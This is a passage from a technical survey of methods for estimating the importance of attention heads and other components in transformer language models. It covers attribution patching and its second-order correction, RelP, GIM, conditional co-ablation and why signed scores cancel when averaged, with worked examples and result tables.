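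Integrated gradients takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten integration points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. The method is therefore a useful benchmark for one head at a time, but a poor substitute for activation patching, which gives a head's exact effect in one forward pass.

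A version that needs less compute moves all the activations together, so ten points take only ten forward and backward passes regardless of the number of heads. However, as Zhang and Wang point out, each gradient then also depends on changes to every other component, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one head in an otherwise clean run.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own method adds the second-order term, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, to the AtP score, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Two backward passes can compute this term without building all of $H$. The first computes the gradient and records the steps. The dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ is a single number, which the second pass differentiates to give the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. Half the dot product of $\delta$ and $H\delta$ is the correction. Like integrated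 gradients, this method reduces the approximation error but doesn't separate the paths.

The correction can overshoot. In the last example, it raises the score from 0.1 to 2.1 because it omits the third-order term, which is −1.1. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal steps and applies the correction at each one. Here the result is $1 + 1.1/K^2$, or 1.275 with two steps and 1.044 with five.

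The correction was tested on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
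| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |

The correction works well on the names task in GPT-2 and Llama, but a single step doubles the error in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large changes in activation. The errors that remain in Pythia and Gemma are harder to explain. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases, but in Pythia its error rose from 17.3% with ten points to 18.5% with 35. Either the gradient changes too abruptly for 35 points to capture, or some of the error does not come from curvature.

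Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the ratio of the second-order term to the AtP score, predicts errors moderately well. On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were off by that much.

They recommend correcting only the flagged components, and report that on the names task in GPT-2 this achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. This saving seems doubtful for the one-step correction, because computing the reliability score already requires the second-order term, and correcting the estimate then takes one addition. Flagging makes more sense for choosing which heads get the multi-step version or exact patching.

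The cost of the correction itself depends on how one computes it. Handling each head separately takes two backward passes per head, which is more than the one forward pass needed to patch the head exactly. Zhang and Wang describe a way to correct all the heads together with one extra backward pass, and measured 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for AtP. But if we apply the Hessian-vector product to two heads at once, the part belonging to the first head is

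$$\tfrac12\left(\delta_1^{\top}H_{11}\delta_1 + \delta_1^{\top}H_{12}\delta_2\right).$$

The second term is an interaction with the other head, and it would be absent if we patched the first head alone. With 144 heads, each head has 143 such interactions, so the fast version is accurate only if these interactions are small or cancel.

In the same paper's comparison on attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error by 34% and the second-order correction reduced it by 77%. This isn't a fair test of GradDrop, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation and describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient from components whose activation region changes, whereas the method of Kramár and colleagues drops one layer at a time.

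### Head L4H11 in GPT-2

Zhang and Wang give one detailed example of a head that AtP ranks much too low. On 50 prompts from the names task, L4H11 had the seventh-largest measured effect of GPT-2's 144 heads, but AtP ranked it 27th.

| | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| AtP | 0.174 | 27 |
| AtP with second-order correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The AtP score is too small by a factor of 4.4. The correction closes about 39% of the gap, and the reliability score of 1.32 is far above the threshold, so this head would have been flagged.

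AtP found 14 of the true top 15 heads, 19 of the top 20 and 25 of the top 26, while the corrected ranking found them all. The head AtP missed each time must be L4H11, which is the seventh most important but which AtP ranked 27th. A researcher who patched only AtP's top 26 heads would have overlooked it. The correction also raised the number of correct heads in the top ten from eight to nine, but L4H11 was still missing.

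L4H11 is a clear false negative, and the tests of GradDrop gave no detailed example of one for an attention head. It is less clear that path cancellation caused the error. L4H11 is in an early layer, so opposing paths could go through many later layers, but Zhang and Wang don't report its effects through separate paths. They attribute the error to a large change in activation and a nonlinear response. Edge attribution or one GradDrop sweep could test whether large opposing terms are also involved.

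The head's role is uncertain too. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, which detects that a word appeared earlier, but the diagonal attention pattern they describe would also fit a head that attends to the previous token. They also label L9H9 a Negative Name Mover and L10H7 a Name Mover, the reverse of the roles these heads have in other studies of GPT-2.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the AtP formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use a different backward rule for each kind of operation:

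| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant slope |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Multiplication by a gate | Divide the result equally between the two factors |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants (not used in their tests) |

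For activation functions, RelP uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, which can change the sign. For example, GELU, a common activation function, turns an input of −1 into −0.159. Its slope there is −0.083, but the ratio is +0.159. The table compares the slope and the ratio for two replacement values.

| Replacement for −1 | True change in output | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
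|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| −3 | +0.155 | +0.167 | −0.317 |

When the replacement is zero, RelP is exact and the gradient has the wrong sign. With a replacement of −3, the gradient is nearly right and RelP has the wrong sign. Since the rule can reverse the sign of a path through a neuron, two paths that cancel under AtP may reinforce each other under RelP, and vice versa. RelP doesn't keep the paths apart, because its backward pass still adds them.

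It performed well in tests, though. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task, with the two names swapped in the second prompt. The table gives the correlations with the measured effects.

| Model | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
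| GPT-2 Medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP greatly improved the estimates for MLP outputs in most models. For attention outputs, AtP was already good in six of the eight models, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. The main exception was GPT-2 Large, where RelP raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.965. Both methods did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

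RelP also did better than AtP on the residual stream in every model. This fits what Kramár and colleagues expected, which was that freezing the normalisation divisor would help with large patches and often hurt with small ones. The attention results appear to be for whole-layer outputs, so they may not carry over to single heads. Even a high correlation doesn't rule out false negatives.

RelP needs no more passes than AtP, but it also requires choosing rules that suit the model's architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues think a better attention rule might improve the results for attention outputs.

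### GIM and attention to interchangeable values

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) examines a form of cancellation inside the attention softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that have the same value vector. If we lower the comparison score for one position, the softmax moves the attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same unless we lower both scores.

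The gradient with respect to the comparison score $a_j$ shows why. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ is the effect on the output logit of increasing that weight, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big).$$

The sum in brackets is the average effect of the positions the head attends to. If they all have the same effect, the difference is zero. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and effects of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first position is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The score is low because the first two positions are interchangeable, even though their attention weights are far from 0 and 1.

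GIM (gradient interaction modifications) makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even. The forward pass doesn't change.
2. It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant.
3. It divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two variable quantities, such as queries and keys.

The first change, raising the temperature, gives more weight to a position with a different value, so the terms cancel less closely. Suppose the comparison scores are 4, 4 and 0, and the effects are again 1, 1 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, the third position has a weight of only 0.009, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.0045 for the first score. At a temperature of 2, which Edin and colleagues use, the third position's weight is 0.063, and the same formula gives 0.030.

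If the goal is to measure total effect, however, the original near-zero gradient was right, because changing one score has almost no effect on the output. GIM deliberately gives credit to a component even when other positions would make up for its loss. The QK fix in AtP\* recomputes all the attention weights after a patch, so it includes the softmax's redistribution of attention, although Edin and colleagues say that AtP\* ignores it. In this example, the QK fix would also give a score near zero, because it estimates the effect of changing one query or key.

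Edin and colleagues tested GIM by removing components cumulatively, starting with either the highest or the lowest scores, and measuring the change in the output. They report that GIM did significantly better than earlier gradient methods across seven models and six datasets. Removing several components together can reveal redundancy that removing one would not, and GIM should have an advantage when components are redundant.

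Zhang and Wang tested GIM against the effects of patching single heads. For the five most important heads, its error was significantly higher than AtP's in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the names task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7% and AtP's was 18.1%. In a separate comparison on heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. It may therefore help with typical heads but worsen estimates for the most important ones. These results make GIM a reasonable choice for finding groups of redundant components, but not for ranking heads by their individual total effects.

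### Backups that appear only after a removal

None of these methods can reliably find a dormant backup head while the rest of the model is working normally. Gong and colleagues showed that such a head can look the same as a useless one in the intact model, so a better approximation of its effect there won't help. Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares the effect of removing a head before and after removing a chosen set of primary heads $\mathcal{S}$:

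$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ from the intact model})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit change across possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities and averaged over prompts and positions. If removing a head raises every logit by 1, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the model's probabilities stay the same.

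On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed the three main Name Movers and scored the remaining 141 heads. Scoring them takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per batch of prompts. The method separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for GradDrop, the best method that uses only the intact model.

Comparing the two conditions is important because ranking heads only by their effect after the removal also gives high scores to heads that were important from the start. That ranking gave 0.758. Gong and colleagues also computed AtP\* scores in both conditions and used the difference, which gave 0.938. Gradients can therefore find these backups almost as well as exact removals if we compute them in both the damaged and the clean model.

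The score depends heavily on the choice of primary heads. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the Name Movers in depth and in the damage caused by removal. With these sets, the score fell to an average of 0.40, no better than chance. A researcher therefore needs to know the primary heads first, and an earlier false negative could leave one out.

Taking the difference in size can also miss a backup whose effect changes sign. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the Name Movers, L11H2 switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it, but its effect shrank in size. If we squared L11H2's contributions to the logit difference instead of the full measure, it would score below zero.

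### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Target | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | Estimated effect of each connection | Same passes as AtP, but many more scores to verify | Opposition that starts after the receiving component |
| Path patching | Measured effect of a chosen path | A separate run for each path and prompt pair | Paths that nobody chose to test |
| Attribution graphs | Signed contributions between features | Training a substitute for the MLP blocks, then a graph for each prompt | Effects on where heads attend |
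| Integrated gradients, one head at a time | Total effect of a head | Several forward and backward passes per head | Opposing paths remain combined |
| Second-order correction | Total effect of a head | One extra backward pass for all heads together | Large changes, and interactions between heads in the fast version |
| RelP | Total effect, with modified backward rules | Same passes as AtP | Opposing paths remain combined, and some replacement values suit the rules badly |
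| GIM | Importance that redundant attention would hide | One modified backward pass | Individual effects of the most important heads |
| Conditional co-ablation | Backups for a chosen set of heads | Two runs per candidate head, plus two shared runs | Backups for heads outside the set, or whose effect changes sign without growing |

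## Why do signed scores shrink when they are averaged over examples?

Even if every head's score were exact on every example, positive and negative scores could cancel in the average and make an important head look irrelevant. Training also makes the averages small more generally, because the mean gradient with respect to every head's mask gate is zero at a minimum of the training loss.

### A head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others

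In copy suppression, for example, an attention head lowers the logit of an already favoured token, which helps when that token is wrong and hurts when it is right.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.8. The head lowers A's logit by 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to A's logit is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if A is the right answer, and 0.8 if B is. Turning the gate up lowers A's logit, so the gate gradient has the opposite sign. If the model's probabilities are accurate, A is right on 80% of such inputs.

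| Right answer | Share of inputs | Gate gradient | Change in loss if we remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.2 | −0.135 |
| B | 20% | −0.8 | +0.865 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.065 |

The gate gradients average to exactly zero, although the head affects every prediction. The last column gives the exact effect of raising A's logit by 1. These effects partly cancel too, but removing the head would still raise the average loss by 0.065.

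The mean gate gradient is zero because the model's probabilities are accurate. If A were right on 90% of the inputs, the mean would be 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.1, and further training would weaken the head.

Rushing and Nanda found that removing a head from a real model improves some predictions, which fits this pattern. Averages over whole datasets seem more stable. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on an out-of-domain test set for each of their two models, and the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5. But a head's effect on a test set is already an average, so it can stay the same while the sign of its effect varies from sentence to sentence.

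### Why training pushes the mean towards zero

The last step in a head multiplies the averaged value vector $z$ by an output matrix $W$, so the gated output is $\xi W z$. Scaling the gate therefore has the same effect as scaling every entry of $W$. By the chain rule, the gate gradient on an example $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_x}{\partial \xi}\Big|_{\xi=1} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_x}{\partial W_{ij}} = \langle W, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_x\rangle.$$

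The right-hand side is the inner product of the matrix with its own gradient: we multiply each entry by its derivative and add up the results. Since $W$ is the same for every example, we can average the gradients first:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_x}{\partial \xi}\right] = \big\langle W, \nabla_W\, \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}_x]\big\rangle.$$

At a stationary point of the training loss, such as a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero for every weight, so the mean gate gradient over the training distribution is also zero.

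| Example | Gradient for the two entries | Gate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2 | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.4, 0.4 | 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.4 = −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.1, −0.6 | 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.6) = −0.8 |
| Mean | 0, 0 | 0 |

If turning a head up slightly would lower the average loss, the model is not yet at a stationary point, and gradient descent can still reduce the loss by enlarging $W$. At a stationary point, the signed mean is zero for the most important head as well as for a useless one, so it can't distinguish them.

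The mean over a subset of the training data can be far from zero even when the mean over all of it is zero. If a head's gate gradient averages −0.99 on 1% of the data and +0.01 on the other 99%, the overall mean is zero. A signed mean over a narrow set of prompts can therefore be informative even when the mean over all the training data is not.

The same result holds for AtP with zero as the replacement value, since that score is the gate gradient with the sign reversed. It also holds for replacing a head's output with its average, if the attention layer has an output bias (a learned vector added at every position). At a stationary point the mean gradient for this bias is zero, so a fixed replacement vector contributes nothing to the mean score. The result doesn't hold for matched pairs such as the names prompts, where the replacement value varies with the clean prompt.

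### What an L2 penalty changes

An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training objective, to discourage large weights. At a stationary point of the combined objective, the gradient of the average loss has to balance the gradient of the penalty, so it equals $-\lambda W$. The mean gate gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_x}{\partial \xi}\right] = -\lambda\,\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

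where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$.

Every head now appears to help, because the penalty keeps each head's output matrix slightly smaller than the size that would minimise the loss alone. The ranking depends only on the size of that matrix. For example, with $\lambda = 0.0001$, heads with squared norms of 50 and 200 have mean gate gradients of −0.005 and −0.02. The second head looks four times as important, but we could have calculated that ratio from the weights without running the model.

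AdamW, a widely used optimiser, applies weight decay separately from the gradient and rescales the gradient for each weight. When its average update is zero, each squared weight in the formula is multiplied by a factor that depends on the typical size of that weight's gradient. The mean is still negative for every head, but the ranking now depends on these gradient sizes as well as the weights.

### New tasks, other metrics and unfinished training

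The derivation assumes that we compute the scores with the training loss on the training distribution. Michel and colleagues normally used training data or a sample of it, but for their translation model they used news test sets from 2009 to 2012. Signed means on those test sets wouldn't have to be zero even if training had fully converged.

Changing the metric can also change the result. In the example with tokens A and B, the head lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong tokens by 1 on 80% of inputs and raises it by 1 on the rest. Its mean gate gradient for the logit difference is therefore −0.6, so the head looks harmful, even though removing it would raise the average loss.

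In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky scored a network's units with gate gradients of the absolute output error instead of the usual squared error. If a network has converged on squared error, its mean gate gradient for absolute error need not be zero. They found that the derivative fluctuated strongly over time, so they used a running average that weighted the old value by 0.8 and the new derivative by 0.2. This average keeps the signs, so opposing examples can still cancel.

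If training stops before convergence, the signed mean partly shows whether the output matrix $W$ was still growing. A small gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\lVert W\rVert^2$ by about $-2\eta\langle W,\nabla_W \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}_x]\rangle$, which is $-2\eta$ times the mean gate gradient. A negative mean therefore indicates that the next steps would enlarge the matrix. This is useful information about training, but a head whose matrix has already reached its best size can be far more important than one whose matrix is still growing.

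Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann, in *Early Brain Damage*, tested how much the first-order term helps when pruning individual weights after early stopping. They removed half the weights from small networks on three datasets, then retrained the networks. Adding the first-order term to a second-order estimate reduced test error on Boston housing data from 0.2275 to 0.2178, but slightly increased the error on the other two datasets. A third version, which estimated the increase in loss from removing each weight after training had converged, gave the lowest error on all three. Tresp and colleagues describe the improvement as "not dramatic".

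### How pruning methods dealt with the zero mean

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla assumed that pruning takes place at a minimum of the training loss, and so dropped the first-order term. They scored a weight $u_k$ by $\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight. On a 2,578-parameter network that recognised handwritten digits, the sum of these scores predicted the increase in loss well for up to about 800 deleted parameters.

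The same formula applies to a gate. In the example with tokens A and B, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the head is 0.08. The actual increase is 0.065, and the mean first-order score is zero.

*A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022) also leaves out the first-order term. It scores heads by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix for their mask gates. The mean of the squared gate gradients estimates this diagonal. In the example, this mean is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the same as the second derivative. Gradients with opposite signs don't cancel because they are squared before averaging.

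In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues scored feature maps, the outputs of individual filters in image networks. They kept the first-order term, $y = h\,\partial C/\partial h$ for an activation $h$ and a cost $C$, but took its absolute value. They argued that $\partial C/\partial h$ tends to zero with enough training, so $y$ has a mean of zero and Optimal Brain Damage ignores it. But the variance of $y$ is not zero, and they used the mean of $|y|$, which is proportional to the standard deviation of $y$ when $y$ is normally distributed.

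Their conclusion about the mean is correct for these networks, but the reason they give is imprecise. Training to a stationary point makes the average gradient zero for each weight, but the gradient for an activation can remain large on individual examples. If that gradient went to zero on every example, $y$ would have no variance either. A better argument is that their filters feed into a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by a positive number therefore multiplies its output after the ReLU by the same number, so the derivation used for attention heads also works here, with the filter's weights and bias in place of $W$.

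First-order scores are still used to prune heads. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), for example, combines one with a score based on attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

### Do measured effects cancel too?

The zero mean is a result about gradients, but measured effects can also cancel. To find out how much they do, Kramár and colleagues patched components on their 120 pairs of names prompts and computed a cancellation ratio for each component:

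$$1-\frac{\left|\sum_x I(n;x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(n;x)|}$$

Here $I(n;x)$ is the measured effect of patching component $n$ on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign, and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel exactly. The table compares two components on four pairs.

| | Effects | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of absolute values | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
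| Component C | +0.9, −0.6, +0.4, −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Component D | +0.3, +0.2, +0.4, −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Component C has much larger effects than D, but D's signed mean is four times as large as C's. In general, the size of the signed mean equals the mean absolute effect multiplied by one minus the cancellation ratio.

Kramár and colleagues computed the ratio for models of several sizes and report that cancellation across prompts is frequent. They give this as their reason for taking absolute values before averaging, but they didn't measure how many false negatives taking absolute values prevents.

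They also separated components by their total absolute effect, which makes the ratio easier to interpret because a high ratio matters only if the individual effects are large. A component with negligible effects can have a high ratio just because those effects vary randomly in sign. If the effects on 120 independent pairs were normally distributed around zero, the ratio would be about $1 - 1/\sqrt{120}$, or 0.91.

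A more accurate gradient estimate would not remove this cancellation, because the ratio uses measured patching effects. In the example with tokens A and B, the true effects of removing the head have a ratio of 0.77.

Estimation errors can make the problem worse, much as they do when paths cancel within one example. Suppose a component's effect is +1 on half the pairs and −0.8 on the other half, so the mean is 0.1. If the gradient underestimates the positive effects by 10%, the estimated mean is only 0.05. The relative error in the mean can be up to $1/(1-\text{ratio})$ times the largest relative error in the individual scores, or 9 times here.

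Kramár and colleagues are inconsistent about what the AtP score should estimate. They formally define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average signed effect, but their AtP score takes absolute values before averaging. A component with an effect of +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the rest therefore has a contribution of 0 and an ideal AtP score of 1. Elsewhere they write that they average the magnitudes of the effects, which would make 1 the correct value. Whether the AtP score of 1 is a false positive depends on which definition one uses.

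### When the signed mean is the right quantity

If we prune a head, we remove it on every input. The resulting change in the average loss is exactly the mean of the signed changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}_x^{\text{without}}] - \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}_x^{\text{with}}] = \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}_x^{\text{without}}-\mathcal{L}_x^{\text{with}}].$$

Head A in the first section has an effect of +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, so its average effect is zero. It is therefore a good candidate for removal if only the average loss matters, although a ranking by absolute effects would keep it.

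This conclusion depends on the mix of inputs. If the share of inputs on which the head helps rises from 50% to 70%, removing it raises the average loss by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The individual effects also matter if poor performance on one group of inputs is unacceptable, or if we want to know what the head does.

The mean of the true effects is the right quantity for pruning, but the mean of the first-order scores can estimate it poorly. On the training distribution of a converged model, the first-order mean would be close to zero even for heads whose removal does serious damage. Measuring the effects directly avoids this problem and is often practical, since removing each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in turn takes 144 runs over a sample of text. A second-order score needs less computation but is still approximate. On a new task, the signed first-order mean may work better, especially if a head's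 effects mostly have the same sign and the loss is close to linear.

Even exact signed effects can be a poor guide for removing many components. Molchanov and colleagues measured how removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in an image network changed the loss on a dataset of birds. They then pruned the network in two orders without updating the measurements. Removing the maps with the smallest absolute changes in loss first preserved accuracy better than starting with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most. They attribute this to instability that builds up when each removal changes the network a lot. Both orders used the change in loss over the whole dataset, so the difference can't come from cancellation between examples.

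## What do absolute values repair, and how do they inflate noise?

Signed scores can cancel when we average them over examples, and on the training data of a converged model they average to about zero for every head. The usual remedy is to take the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. Michel and colleagues define a head's importance this way:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

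"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" calls the absolute value "crucial" because, without it, examples with large positive and negative contributions cancel each other. But its main pruning experiments compare the absolute-value score with the measured effect of removing each head on its own, not with a signed score, so they don't show how much the absolute value improves the ranking.

Later pruning work has kept the absolute value. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) used it to score heads in 48-head transformers that classify rows of tables. The study removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads on each of 40 datasets. Of the 160 cases, removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved accuracy best in 116, random removal in 33 and removing the highest-scoring heads first in 11. The score contains useful information,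 but random removal did best in about a fifth of the cases, and this study did not compare the score with a signed one either.

### A bound on the damage from pruning

*Entropy Meets Importance* gives a theoretical reason for absolute values. Write $g_h$ for the gate gradient of head $h$ on one example. Removing the head lowers its gate from 1 to 0, so to first order the loss changes by $-g_h$. For a set $P$ of removed heads, the average first-order change is

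$$-\sum_{h\in P}\mathbb{E}[g_h] \;\le\; \sum_{h\in P}\mathbb{E}|g_h|.$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the heads' absolute scores. The full bound in the paper adds a term for curvature:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \sum_{h\in P}\mathbb{E}|g_h| + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h\in P}\lVert A_h\rVert^2,$$

where $A_h$ is the head's output before the final matrix and $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to these outputs. For a fixed number of removed heads, choosing those with the lowest absolute scores makes the first term as small as possible.

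Removing heads with very low absolute scores is therefore safe to first order. But absolute scores may not give the best ranking, because the signed sum on the left is the first-order change itself, and the absolute sum is only an upper bound on it. For example, a head whose gate gradient is +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half adds 1 to the bound and nothing to the average first-order change.

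A better argument for absolute values is that they also bound how much removing a head can raise the loss on part of the data. For any group that makes up a fraction $q$ of the examples, the average first-order increase in loss is at most $\mathbb{E}|g_h|/q$. If a head's absolute score is 0.01, removing it can raise the loss on any tenth of the examples by at most 0.1 on average, to first order. A signed mean of 0.01 gives no such guarantee, since a large increase on one group could be offset by a large decrease on another.

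Neither version of the bound makes the absolute score reliable for heavy pruning. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, BERT's accuracy on two classification tasks dropped sharply once the share of heads pruned by this score passed a certain point. Some of the low-scoring heads removed at that point had attended strongly to words that express sentiment. Adding attention entropy to the score, as the paper proposes, improved quality by up to 15.2%. However, attending to an informative word doesn't prove that a head uses it. Redundancy could also cause a sharp drop, if several low-scoring heads can replace each other until the last one is removed.

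### The score of a head whose average is zero

Taking absolute values has a cost, because a head's score then depends on how much its per-example scores vary as well as on their mean. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their absolute values follow a folded normal distribution, with mean

$$\mathbb{E}|X| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\left(1-2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\right),$$

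where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $\mu$ is zero, only the first term remains, and the score is about 0.80 times the standard deviation. Compare a head whose scores vary around zero with one whose scores are almost the same on every example:

| Head | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable head | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
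| Steady head | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The variable head ranks higher, and using more examples won't change this. The standard error of its estimated score falls from about 0.06 with 100 examples to about 0.006 with 10,000, but the estimate settles at 0.80, whereas the signed mean moves towards zero.

How much the absolute value adds depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which statisticians call the coefficient of variation.

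| Standard deviation divided by mean | Mean absolute score divided by mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 4.07 |

Taking absolute values hardly changes the result for a head whose scores vary by half their mean, but a head whose scores vary by five times their mean gets a score four times as large as its average effect.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the standard deviation of edge scores across inputs, relative to their mean, in GPT-2 Small. When they patched the edges exactly, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the same effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, taking absolute values before averaging would raise the mean by about 1% for a typical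 exact effect, but by more than 17% for many of the EAP estimates.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the gradient estimate adds substantial noise to the real variation between inputs. But they report that the estimates generally had a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. Independent noise would have raised the standard deviation, so it can't fully explain the results. The means must have shrunk by a larger factor than the standard deviations, perhaps because the linear estimate misses much of the effect on some inputs or gets its sign wrong.

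### Real variation and estimation error

Whether 0.80 is too high for the variable head depends on why its scores vary. Backpropagation computes the gate gradient exactly for each example, apart from rounding and any active randomness, such as dropout. If the gradient is +1 on one sentence and −1 on another, the loss responds to the gate in opposite ways on the two sentences. If removing the head also changes these losses by about 1 in opposite directions, the head matters on both sentences and its high absolute score is correct. A copy-suppressing head behaves this way.

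Using the gradient to predict the effect of removing or patching a head introduces error. Suppose removing the head changes nothing, but the linear estimate is off by +1 on half the examples and −1 on the rest. These errors cancel in a signed mean, but the mean absolute value is 1.

A head's scores can contain both real variation and error. If the true effects and the errors are independent and normal with mean zero, their variances add. The table gives the resulting scores for four heads.

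| Standard deviation of true effects | Standard deviation of errors | Correct mean absolute effect | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise the score of the head with real effects by only 12%, but they give a useless head a score of 0.40. Absolute values therefore mostly distort the lower part of a ranking, unless the errors are as large as the effects of the important heads.

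We can't tell from the scores alone which row of the table a head belongs to. To find out, we can patch the head on, say, 50 of the examples and compare the measured effects with the scores. If the measured effects vary about as much as the scores and rise and fall with them, the variation in the scores is real. If the measured effects are all close to zero, the variation is error. This takes one forward pass per example for each head, so it is practical only for a small number of heads.

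The replacement value is another source of variation. The same clean prompt can give quite different scores with different noise prompts, which is why the study of the Hydra effect used 15 replacements for each prompt. To measure how much the head matters on the clean prompt, we can average the signed scores over the replacements before taking the absolute value. With 16 independent replacements, variation with a standard deviation of 1 would then add only 0.20 to the score of a useless head. Averaging would not remove an error that is the same for every replacement.

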